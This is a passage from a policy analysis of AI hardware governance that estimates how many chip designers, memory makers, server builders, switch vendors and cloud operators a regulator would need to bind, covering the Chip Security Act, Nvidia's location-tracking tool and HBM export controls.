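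Binding the design partners wouldn't reduce the number of firms to supervise much today. Nvidia and Broadcom together cover the same 80 percent or so of computing power as Nvidia and Google, plus whatever Meta and OpenAI make through Broadcom. The advantage would grow if more AI companies commissioned their own chips. If five more each did so through Broadcom and reached 2 percent of the world's computing power, a regulator that worked through Broadcom would avoid having to supervise five new firms, as it would if it worked through the cloud companies.

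Broadcom's customers can't replace it easily. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes a Broadcom packaging platform that holds more than 6,000 square millimeters of silicon and up to 12 stacks of memory, compared with about 2,500 square millimeters of silicon in conventional designs. But a burdensome rule on Broadcom alone would send some customers to Marvell or MediaTek and encourage others to do more of the design themselves, as Amazon does. The rule would have to bind all the main design partners at once.

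### Chips that never leave the company

Google and Amazon use many of their accelerators in their own data centers and rent out the computing power. A rule that applies when a company sells an accelerator to its final user would therefore miss most of the Google TPUs and Amazon Trainiums made so far, which account for about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

A rule based on exports has a different gap. Under US law, moving goods abroad counts as an export even without a sale, so Google would need to comply when it sent TPUs to its own data center in Finland. It would not need to when it installed chips in Iowa. Epoch AI estimates that two sites Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to some 670,000 H100s. An export rule would cover none of them. This hardly matters if the aim is to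 stop smuggling to China, but a government that relied on the rule to learn about very large training runs would miss some of the biggest clusters in the world.

More of Google's TPUs are now going to outside buyers. *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia's AI Chip Supremacy* (Oman Observer) reports that Broadcom sold $10 billion of Google's chips to Anthropic, which then ordered another $11 billion. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) notes that in October OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, that Oracle became the first big cloud outside Google to offer them, and that Anthropic disclosed roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to them. As this business grows, sales rules will cover more of Google's designs. But a duty on Google's sales alone would have missed the Anthropic deal, because Broadcom was the seller. A rule that applied when a chip was made, or when an operator installed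 it, would cover the chip whoever owned it.

### Why a designer can build a rule into the chip

A governance feature depends on an accelerator's circuits, firmware and secret keys, and only the chip's designer works on all three. The designer also signs the firmware, so it can add a location check to chips already in use if their hardware supports one.

Updates give the designer some influence after delivery, because AI software changes quickly and an operator that stopped accepting new firmware and drivers would gradually lose fixes and performance. A smuggler might accept that loss. An owner who keeps a cluster off the internet and never updates it can avoid any feature that wasn't in the chip at delivery, unless the designer made the original firmware expire.

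Binding the chip designer works best when a different company operates the chips. Whereas Nvidia would be checking another company if it verified the location of a customer's GPU in Malaysia, Google would be checking itself if it did the same for a TPU in its own data center, because it both signs the firmware and runs the machine. A design mandate for Google or Amazon would therefore do little without an outside inspector, though there would still be few firms to inspect.

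### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to reveal whether they have gone to a prohibited destination. As introduced in May 2025, it defined the covered products by the existing export-control categories for advanced chips and computers that contain them, so it would apply to a TPU or an AMD chip above the legal thresholds as well as to an Nvidia GPU. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes extensively from the later version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026.

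In that version, a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Examples include location checks that time a chip's replies and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. A covered product needs only one mechanism, which the Secretary of Commerce chooses after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The requirement applies whenever a covered product is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect.

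The first stage therefore might not change any chip designs. If the Secretary chose audits, Nvidia could keep selling the same hardware while inspectors counted it abroad. The bill leaves tougher features to a second stage, after the Commerce Department has assessed them. The bill's deadlines have become longer since 2025.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
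| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

The Commerce Department could act sooner than these limits require. If Congress enacted the March version at the end of December 2026, the first requirement would be due by the end of 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030. The reporting rule would be useful even with weak mechanisms, because someone would have to tell BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or found signs of tampering. The bill would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

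Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits give a dishonest operator time to hide evidence, and that inspections should be random. This is a fair criticism of audits meant to find out what a data center is doing, but it applies less to audits meant to catch smuggling. An operator that has shipped its GPUs to China can't easily bring them back for a scheduled audit, and replacements would have the wrong serial numbers. Random inspections would still be better, because several operators could pass the same chips around.

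Congress had not decided on the Chip Security Act by the start of December. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports a July effort to add three export-control measures, including the act, to the annual defense bill, which is attractive because Congress passes one nearly every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Negotiators then had to agree on one text, which Rehman expected them to do in December.

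Senator Tim Scott's endorsement on December 3, his first signal of support according to Political Wire, makes inclusion more likely, but it doesn't show which deadlines or mechanisms the final text will contain. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia privately told the bill's sponsor that tracking was feasible, so a lack of technology is unlikely to be the obstacle.

### Fleet Intelligence and the overseas neoclouds

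In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, free software that operators install to track where their GPUs are, watch for faults and check cryptographically that the chips are genuine and unaltered. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a managed service with open-source code.

Operators could at first choose whether to use Nvidia's tracking tool. Early in November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to register with the tool to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also said it would apply the new US remote-access rules worldwide and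 continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

A single company's decision will thus apply to neoclouds in dozens of countries. BIS would have struggled to reach them all, because it would have had to find each one, establish jurisdiction and perhaps ask a foreign government for help. Nvidia can make the tool a condition of getting more GPUs. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a base in Malaysia, who says his company will gladly promise to use the tool if that helps customers get approval.

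NVIDIA says its location verification tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, which is about 1.4 percent of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells it had shipped outside China by October 2025, and a smaller share of everything it has shipped since. The new requirement also leaves out American neoclouds, hyperscalers and companies that run GPUs only for themselves. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date, no list of chips and no penalty for refusing.

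The tool's evidence also has limits. Signed reports work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so the 4 million Hoppers outside China can't provide them. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks based on reply times are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Light covers 20 miles and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so an unexplained delay of that length makes the location uncertain by about 20 miles. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China but not two data centers in the same city, and a well-equipped adversary might fake a location. The location also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company renting GPUs in Malaysia would pass the test.

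### If Nvidia changed its policy

The neocloud requirement is Nvidia's own policy, which it can end. Nvidia announced it three days before Huang was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee about China's access to its chips. Political pressure may keep the policy in place for a while. But if that pressure eased, or a competitor started selling similar chips without tracking, Nvidia would have a commercial reason to make exceptions, and outsiders might not notice them. A buyer who broke the condition would be breaking a promise to Nvidia, which could decide that keeping the customer mattered more than enforcing the condition.

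Blackwell chips would still contain their secret keys, and another organization could run the open-source code. But that organization would probably need Nvidia's help to confirm which keys belonged to genuine chips, and a later firmware update could change what the chips report. A government could prepare for this by requiring designers to deposit the verification records with an independent body and to give notice before changing the relevant firmware.

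Legal duties would be harder for Nvidia to drop. BIS could require location reports as a condition of the export licenses that neoclouds in Malaysia or Singapore now need. An operator that stopped reporting would then breach its license, whatever Nvidia's policy was. The Chip Security Act would go further and require some location-verification mechanism for every covered export, and the Commerce Department could use audits instead if a designer stopped cooperating. Google and Amazon have no supply contract in which to set such a condition for the chips they both design and run, so any duty would have to come from the law from the start.

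## What can memory makers, server builders and switch vendors enforce?

A regulator needs someone else's records to check how many accelerators Nvidia or Google says it makes. TSMC can count the dies it produces, but the Sophgo case shows that it may not know who ends up with them. Memory makers, server builders and switch vendors also supply parts of the hardware or handle it before an operator turns it on.

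### Three memory makers

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) outside China. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary in an online AI policy publication, puts their share of worldwide HBM wafer production at 97 percent. *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), from the technology market tracker Counterpoint Research, shows how HBM revenue is split among the three. The last row of the table gives the HHI calculated from that split.

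| | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 21% | 18% |
| HHI | about 4,760 | about 4,250 | about 3,910 |

The HHI fell by almost a fifth in a year as Samsung caught up, but it still takes two firms to cover 80 percent of the market and all three to cover 90 or 95 percent.

Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein based these estimates on South Korean export statistics, which show HBM exports by region. The two companies' exports can be told apart because Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong province, while SK Hynix produces in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. The statistics also show destinations, and Malaysia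 took 22 percent of September's exports.

A government with the customs record of every shipment could estimate each company's sales much more accurately than a bank working from regional totals. The public figures are rough. Bernstein's growth rates imply that Samsung and SK Hynix earned nearly the same amount in the second quarter, about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, while Counterpoint Research gives SK Hynix a lead of 17 percentage points for the same months.

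A memory maker usually knows which accelerator its stacks are for, because the accelerator's designer tests each new kind of stack before approving it. It also knows which packaging plant receives them. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) estimates output by supplier and demand by buyer, and names Nvidia as the largest buyer and Google as the fastest-growing. A regulator could ask the three memory makers for the actual numbers each quarter. The memory makers couldn't tell the regulator who ends up owning the accelerators or how they are used.

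### Counting stacks to check accelerators

Every version of an accelerator uses a known number of HBM stacks. Nvidia's B200 has eight and its H200 has six. Anyone who knows how many stacks went into a packaging plant can therefore estimate how many accelerators came out:

stacks received − stacks scrapped − growth in unused stock = stacks per accelerator × accelerators made

Suppose a plant that packages only B200s receives 8.4 million stacks in a year. It scraps 160,000 of them in failed packages and adds 200,000 to its inventory. The other 8.04 million are enough for 1,005,000 accelerators. If Nvidia reports 990,000, somebody has to explain the missing 15,000. Those would have the computing power of about 37,500 H100s, well above Barnett's lower figure for a frontier training run.

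Calculating the number of chips from the number of memory stacks is harder when a plant packages several models. Twenty-four million stacks could go into three million B200s or four million H200s, so the packager has to report how many of each it made. Even the chip's name may not show how many stacks it uses, because the standard H100 has room for six but uses five. The packager also reports its own scrap, so a dishonest one could write off stolen stacks as failures. To check, a regulator could ask for the serial numbers of scrapped stacks, or for the scrap itself.

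The check is useful mainly because it uses another company's records. A designer and a packager that agreed to hide some accelerators would also need a memory maker to falsify its delivery records, or a secret source of memory stacks. Samsung is a partial exception because it both makes memory and packages chips.

BIS already requires a count like this for one small trade. Its *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025) lets an American or allied company send older stacks to certain packaging plants in China without a license. The chip's designer must buy the stacks directly, and the exporter must ship them straight to the plant. Sales to distributors don't qualify.

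If the plant's owner is from neither the United States nor a listed partner country, the finished chips must go back to the exporter, which counts the memory stacks in them. If the count differs from the number it sent by more than 1 percent, that is a red flag. Until the exporter resolves the gap, it can't pass the chips on to the designer or send more memory to the designer or plant involved. If it can't explain the gap, it must report the quantities, the names and the plant's address to BIS within 60 days of noticing it. A plant whose owner is from the United States or a partner country only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the right designer. BIS (2024) also created a separate customs filing code for these exports, so officials can distinguish them from other chip shipments.

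Almost none of the world's AI chips go through this procedure. It covers only memory stacks that perform well below those in current accelerators, and US rules don't require a license when SK Hynix ships memory to TSMC in Taiwan. Checking the main supply would require a new reporting duty, preferably one that South Korea and Taiwan had agreed to. The regulator would also want a tighter tolerance, because a 1 percent gap in the memory for a million B200s is 80,000 stacks, enough for 10,000 accelerators.

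### The ban on loose stacks

The stack count is an exception to a much broader control. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, announced on December 2, 2024, requires a license to send HBM to China, other arms-embargoed countries, or Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. BIS presumes it will refuse the license unless the recipient is a foreign-owned company operating in China. The foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to stacks made in South Korea, so the control binds all three firms.

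BIS set the limit for memory stacks at 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter of area. A recent HBM3E stack moves about 1,200 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 120 square millimeters, which puts it at about 10. Dividing by area stops designers from avoiding the rule by using more, smaller stacks. Every HBM stack in production when BIS set the limit exceeded it, and the license exception only covers stacks below 3.3.

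The rule doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor, as long as the finished chip's main function is processing. BIS reasoned that its existing controls on accelerators were enough for those products. To prevent a workaround, it still counts a stack as memory if the stack is attached to a simple control chip.

The United States has since changed the rules for packaged memory more than those for loose stacks. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales of some accelerators to China case by case instead of presuming a refusal. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a chip qualifies only if its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its processing performance is under a limit. An H200, at 4,800 gigabytes per second, meets the memory test, but a B200, at about 8,000, doesn't. A million H200s would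 bring six million stacks into China, though they would be attached to American processors.

The data-center rule of November 2026 leaves HBM out of its new end-use control, according to Morrison Foerster. That makes sense because data-center operators install accelerators and have no use for loose HBM stacks. A temporary license for some HBM shipments to factories in China expires on December 31 unless BIS extends it.

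### Stockpiles and detachable memory

Chinese buyers had months to prepare for the ban. AI Frontiers says that American officials signaled for nine months that HBM controls were coming, and that Huawei and Baidu stockpiled six million Samsung stacks in that time. Chinese companies reportedly bought another seven million in the month between the announcement and the compliance deadline.

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight memory stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million accelerators if every package worked. The same article uses a 70 percent success rate when it estimates what Chinese-made memory could supply. At that rate, the stockpile would yield about 1.1 million working accelerators, which is still roughly as many as Huawei made in 2024 and 2025 combined.

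These purchases might have given officials an early warning about TSMC. If Samsung's records named the real buyers, they showed Huawei collecting memory for far more accelerators than the output of its known die suppliers could easily explain. Comparing those records with foundry output would have given officials a reason to ask where the dies were coming from. SMIC was a plausible source, so the comparison wouldn't have proved that Sophgo was a front, but it would have given officials evidence that TSMC didn't have on its own.

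The exclusion for packaged memory also soon caused trouble. In late 2024 and early 2025, according to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processors. The product looked like a legal chip, but a buyer in China could remove the memory and put it on an accelerator. The companies' revenue has since returned to normal, so the research firm SemiAnalysis believes this trade has stopped. AI Frontiers proposes that BIS warn chipmakers and packagers to watch for orders in which the memory would be easy to remove.

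Memory makers could ask to see a processor's specifications before shipping high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for it, and refuse the order if the specifications didn't justify the memory. HBM accounts for about half of what an AI chip costs to make, so an order for eight stacks to go beside a cheap controller makes no commercial sense.

A rule on the three firms would still not cover Chinese HBM or accelerators that don't use HBM. Cerebras and Groq, for example, have built AI chips that hold data in fast memory on the processor. Such chips are a small part of the market, but a control on HBM would give buyers a reason to consider them.

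### Who builds an AI server?

Server builders turn accelerators into working computers. Hyperscalers give most of this work to contract manufacturers, chiefly the Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn, which assemble machines to the customer's design or Nvidia's and ship them without a well-known brand. Dell, Supermicro and HPE sell servers under their own names, mostly to neoclouds, businesses and governments. Dell and HPE also pay contract manufacturers to build many of their machines, so one server can appear in the records of two companies.

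Foxconn said in 2025 that it made about 40 percent of the world's AI servers. If that is right and no rival is as large, a regulator would have to cover at least three contract manufacturers to reach 80 percent of production, and four or five is a more realistic guess. To go higher, it would have to add Inventec, Mitac, Celestica and others. Wistron is Wiwynn's largest shareholder but owns less than half of it, so the regulator should probably treat them as two firms.

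Dell, Supermicro and HPE, the three best-known server sellers, together had about a fifth of all server revenue at the end of 2024, according to the market researcher IDC. Direct sales by contract manufacturers made up about 47 percent. These figures are now two years old and include ordinary servers, but they still show that binding only the three brands would leave most of the market uncovered, including the hyperscalers' machines.

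A regulator can license five server builders, but it would struggle even to list the companies that resell their servers. A neocloud or a university may buy Dell servers from a distributor, a local dealer or a company that installs whole data centers. Dell and HPE have thousands of such partners. Most never handle an AI server, but any of them could, and so could a trader with no agreement with either company.

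### From serial number to address

A server builder knows which accelerators went into each machine and where it first sent the machine. Neither TSMC nor Nvidia can be sure of this, although Nvidia knows which GPUs it sold to a builder such as Foxconn. As workers assemble a server, they record the serial numbers of its boards, accelerators and network cards. The builder also has the server's full configuration and first delivery address.

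The obvious duty for server builders is to list each server in a registry. A million B200s would fill 125,000 eight-GPU servers, or about 13,900 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. That is a manageable number of entries for a database, and the builders already have the information in their warranty records. Each entry should list the accelerators as well as the server, because otherwise an owner could sell the accelerators and keep the labelled case.

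Builders could also refuse suspicious orders, though they face the same problem with front companies as foundries do. They can get somewhat better evidence, because a server needs a building with enough electricity and cooling, and a builder can ask for photographs of the site or send an engineer. These checks fit more naturally into sales of the newest equipment. A 72-GPU Nvidia rack weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling, and the supplier's staff often help install it. By contrast, an eight-GPU server from the H100 generation weighs about as much as two people and can go anywhere by truck.

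US export controls cover computers that contain controlled chips, so whoever ships the machines already has some legal duties. Under the November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters can send such equipment to American-owned companies in Malaysia, Singapore and the other newly restricted countries without a license if they report the shipment. The new data-center control also applies to later transfers, and Morrison Foerster notes that it binds whoever has the equipment, even a company that had no part in the original export. The control therefore covers every reseller in principle, but BIS has to find a reseller before it can enforce the control.

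Builders lose track of a server when its first owner resells it, which is why smugglers have found server sellers so useful. A warranty claim or a request for spare parts may show where the machine went, and a builder could offer support only if owners report any resale. Small buyers who need repairs would have a reason to comply, but a smuggler would do without the warranty and look for parts elsewhere.

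Some builders could go further by programming a server's management controller to report which accelerators are present. The controller is a small separate computer that lets the owner restart and monitor the server remotely, and the builder often writes its software. But the owner can disconnect the controller from the internet, and the largest cloud companies commonly install their own version of the software. Nvidia's signed firmware is a better place for a location check. Builders can help most by supplying the address where a later check should find the chip.

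### Switch chips and finished switches

Switches pass data between machines, and large training runs need very fast ones. The companies that make switch chips should be counted separately from those that sell finished switches. Broadcom, Nvidia and Marvell design most of the switch chips available to outside buyers, and Cisco also designs its own. Analysts have commonly put Broadcom's share of the data-center Ethernet chips sold to other companies at 70 percent or more. Nvidia is practically the only supplier for InfiniBand, a rival type of network popular in AI clusters. Rules that bind Broadcom and Nvidia would therefore cover most of the switch chips in large AI clusters, and adding Marvell and Cisco would cover most of the rest outside China.

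The market for finished switches is more divided. IDC estimated that Nvidia had about a quarter of the revenue from data center Ethernet switches in mid-2025, and Arista about a fifth. If no other seller was larger than Arista, it would have taken at least four firms, and probably more, to cover 80 percent of that revenue. Cisco is another large seller, and cloud companies also order switches of their own design from manufacturers such as Celestica and Accton. Resellers handle switches too.

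A switch vendor can estimate the size of a customer's cluster from the number and speed of the ports ordered, and from the layout, which it often helps plan. In a common two-level design, each lower switch uses half of its ports for accelerators and half for links to the upper switches. With p ports per switch, this design can connect at most p²/2 accelerators and uses 3/p switches per accelerator. With 128-port switches, the maximum is 8,192 accelerators, which requires 192 switches. Adding a third level allows more accelerators but uses 5/p switches for each, so a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need about 3,900 of these switches. These figures leave out connections inside a server or rack.

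An order for 3,900 of the fastest switches for one site would be hard for a vendor to overlook. A regulator could require vendors to report such orders or to refuse those from unlicensed operators. But the same Ethernet switches connect ordinary cloud servers, and a customer could split its order among several vendors or buy second-hand.

A switch rule would also miss some very large clusters. Google links each TPU directly to its neighbors and uses optical devices of its own design to route light between groups of chips. It can join 9,216 v7 TPUs this way without buying any switches. That is equivalent to about 21,000 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion.

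### When does networking matter?

Fast networking matters when many accelerators work on the same calculation. In training, groups of chips process different data and then combine their updates to the model, often after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of updates takes up 200 gigabytes. A link of 400 gigabits per second, the usual speed for an H100, carries that in four seconds. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second takes 27 minutes. Engineers spread the transfers over many links and overlap them with calculation, but they can't make up for a difference that large.

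This is why the revoked Executive Order 14110 included networking in its definition of a large cluster. According to Ansari, operators had to report a cluster only if it exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. Reaching that computing speed takes roughly 50,000 H100s using 8-bit numbers, or 100,000 using 16-bit numbers.

A threshold based on connections gives designers and operators a reason to stay just below it. The US chip controls of October 2022 applied only to chips with links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded by slowing the A100's links from 600 to 400 and selling the result in China as the A800. It later made the H800 from the H100 in much the same way. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, but by then Chinese companies had bought many of these chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on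 2,048 H800s, a cluster with about 4 percent of the computing power in the executive order's threshold. A network for that many chips needs only about 48 switches with 128 ports each.

The November 2026 rule instead adds up computing power across linked data centers. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A switch vendor might know that it sold equipment to connect two buildings, but only the operator knows whether it runs them together. Vendors would also be of little help with small sites, because the rule's threshold of 12 million on the US performance scale is about 760 H100s, which fewer than 20 large switches could connect.

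Much AI work doesn't need a large network. Thousands of copies of a trained model, each on its own server or rack, can answer users separately. Generating training data and adapting small models to a new task don't need a large network either. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from the results, needs some networking, but many copies can attempt problems independently and share what they learned only occasionally. Researchers have also developed training methods in which distant groups of chips work independently for hundreds of steps between updates. Ansari warns that software that recognizes training from power and network use becomes less accurate when a customer spreads a training run over several providers.

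### What each industry would add

Allied governments have some leverage over Huawei through memory makers, because its best accelerators have depended on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix. Those two firms and Micron could refuse to supply Huawei, though this leverage will shrink as Chinese HBM improves. Their delivery records would also give regulators a second way to count other companies' accelerators, which will remain useful for chips made in allied countries.

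Controls on server builders would be worthwhile because their records link a chip's serial number to a location. A registry covering most new machines would need records from perhaps five contract manufacturers, plus the branded sellers. It would make Nvidia's location reports more useful, because an inspector could compare a chip's reported location with the place the server builder sent it.

The case for binding switch vendors is weaker. They could add evidence about very large clusters, but Nvidia, which also sells switches, is already on the list as a chip designer, and a cloud operator can describe its own network far better than its switch vendor can.

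## How many cloud operators must a rule bind?

Cloud operators run the finished machines and bill people for using them, so they know more than any hardware supplier about how customers use AI chips. There are hundreds of operators, but a handful own most of the chips.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI made these estimates by dividing each designer's chip sales among its customers, using company accounts, analysts' figures and data on large sites.

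The other four companies' purchases give a rough estimate of their shares. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, Meta for 13, Amazon for 9 and Oracle for 7 or 8. Amazon also has its own Trainium2 chips, which provide almost 5 percent of the world's computing power. If the remaining 41 points of the four companies' combined share are divided in proportion to their spending on Nvidia chips, Microsoft has about 17 percent of the world's computing power, Amazon 12, Meta 11 and Oracle 6.

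CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, with 850 megawatts of active data centers, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025. At the same ratio of chips to power, CoreWeave would have the equivalent of about 780,000 H100s, or 4 percent of the world's total. SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI, had about 615,000, or 3 percent.

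Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. If smuggled chips supply a third of China's computing power, they add another 2 or 3 points.

Everyone else accounts for about 14 percent. This group includes Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and dozens of smaller neoclouds, along with companies that buy machines for their own use and national laboratories. It also includes most state-backed projects. Purchases supported by foreign governments, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI," made up around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of those chips.

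| Share of AI computing power to cover | Operators to bind | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon |
| 70% | 5 | the same three, Meta and Oracle |
| 80% | about 9 | the same five, CoreWeave, SpaceX and two or so others |
| 90% | more than 30 | most of the large neoclouds and many private owners |
| 95% | out of reach | would have to include operators in China |

The seven largest operators have about 78 percent of computing capacity, so a rule meant to cover 90 percent would have to reach another 12 percentage points. If each additional operator had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, or half a percent of the total, the rule would have to bind 24 more operators. The true number is probably higher, because many neoclouds are much smaller than that.

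Ownership of AI chips is slightly less concentrated than general cloud revenue. The top three companies have about 54 percent of AI computing power, compared with 63 percent of cloud revenue. The rough shares above give an HHI of about 1,240, compared with Akimitsu's 1,410 for the cloud. Much of the difference comes from Meta, which had no cloud business when Epoch AI compiled its data in early 2026, so a rule for "cloud providers" would have missed a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

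Smaller buyers may also be gaining share again. Nvidia said its five largest customers made up slightly more than half of its data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and that revenue from its other customers was growing faster.

### Seven operators and five AI developers

A regulator concerned mainly with the most advanced models needs to bind only a few companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

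| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Main operators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

These figures are uncertain. Google DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between research, products and cloud customers. But the operators in the last column are the same seven that own 78 percent of the world's AI computing power. All seven are American, so the United States could bind them without help from the Netherlands or Taiwan, at least at their American sites.

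The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31 percent of the world's total. Slightly more than half of the compute they used went to developers whose parent company also owned the chips. A rule requiring operators to check their customers would in effect have these parent companies inspect themselves.

### What an operator can see and stop

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea of using cloud operators as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. It compares operators to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes deny them boarding, and to banks, which must keep records and help prevent illicit transfers.

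The paper gives operators four roles: protecting models and data from theft, recording how much computing power each customer uses, verifying who the customers are and what kind of work they are doing, and cutting off customers who break the rules. An operator can stop a job that is already running, whereas a foundry could only refuse the next order from a customer who lied.

Most of the necessary information is in the operator's bills. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 H100s for 90 days. If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, the customer gets

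50,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 operations

That is above the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. The operator can't tell from the bill alone whether the customer was training one model or answering millions of users. But Heim and colleagues argue that it could probably tell from basic data on how the hardware is used.

Heim and colleagues say that a cloud operator would need direct access to a customer's code and data to check which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. They hope that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it, could eventually let customers prove such things without revealing anything else. For now, an operator can tell that someone is doing a very large amount of training, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous.

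Heim and colleagues also anticipated the problem of self-inspection, writing that an AI company shouldn't be able to avoid the rules by classifying its work as internal or failing to list itself as a customer. That closes a legal loophole, but someone outside Google would still have to check Google's figures.

### The unfinished rule on customer identity

The US government was already working on identity checks when the paper appeared. An executive order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting servers anonymously. Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that combined the two and would have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to check their customers' identities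 too.

Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers who used computing power at frontier scale. This made sense because most companies training at that scale are American, and the government would have learned nothing about them from a rule limited to foreign customers.

Revoking Executive Order 14110 removed the direct basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in place. The department could therefore still have required identity checks, but it appears never to have issued a final rule. Large operators already know their biggest customers, because a customer spending hundreds of millions of dollars has a contract, a credit check and an account manager. The checks would have made more difference at small operators and resellers.

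### Where to set the threshold

A regulator has to decide how large an operator must be before the rule applies, and how much computing power a customer must rent before the operator has to act. Setting either threshold high saves work but makes evasion easier.

If a customer who wants 50,000 H100s for 90 days rents them all from Oracle, one operator can see all 1.5 × 10^26 operations. If the customer divides the job equally among Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, each operator sees about 8,300 chips and 2.6 × 10^25 operations, and none has a training run to report. A single training run would be awkward to split this way because the sites would need fast links, but the split would hardly matter if the chips were used to answer users.

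A rule that applied only to operators with at least 500,000 H100-equivalents would bind the seven largest, including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, but probably not Nebius, Nscale or Lambda. Half of the customer's chips would then be with operators that had no duty to check anything.

Lowering the operator threshold to 10,000 H100-equivalents would bring in the larger neoclouds. The tail has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so it could contain at most 280 operators of that size. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 would raise that maximum to 2,800. The actual numbers must be lower, since some operators in the tail are far above the minimum, but a regulator would still have to deal with many companies that have no compliance department. A neocloud with 1,000 GPUs might have a few dozen employees and no one who could recognize a front company.

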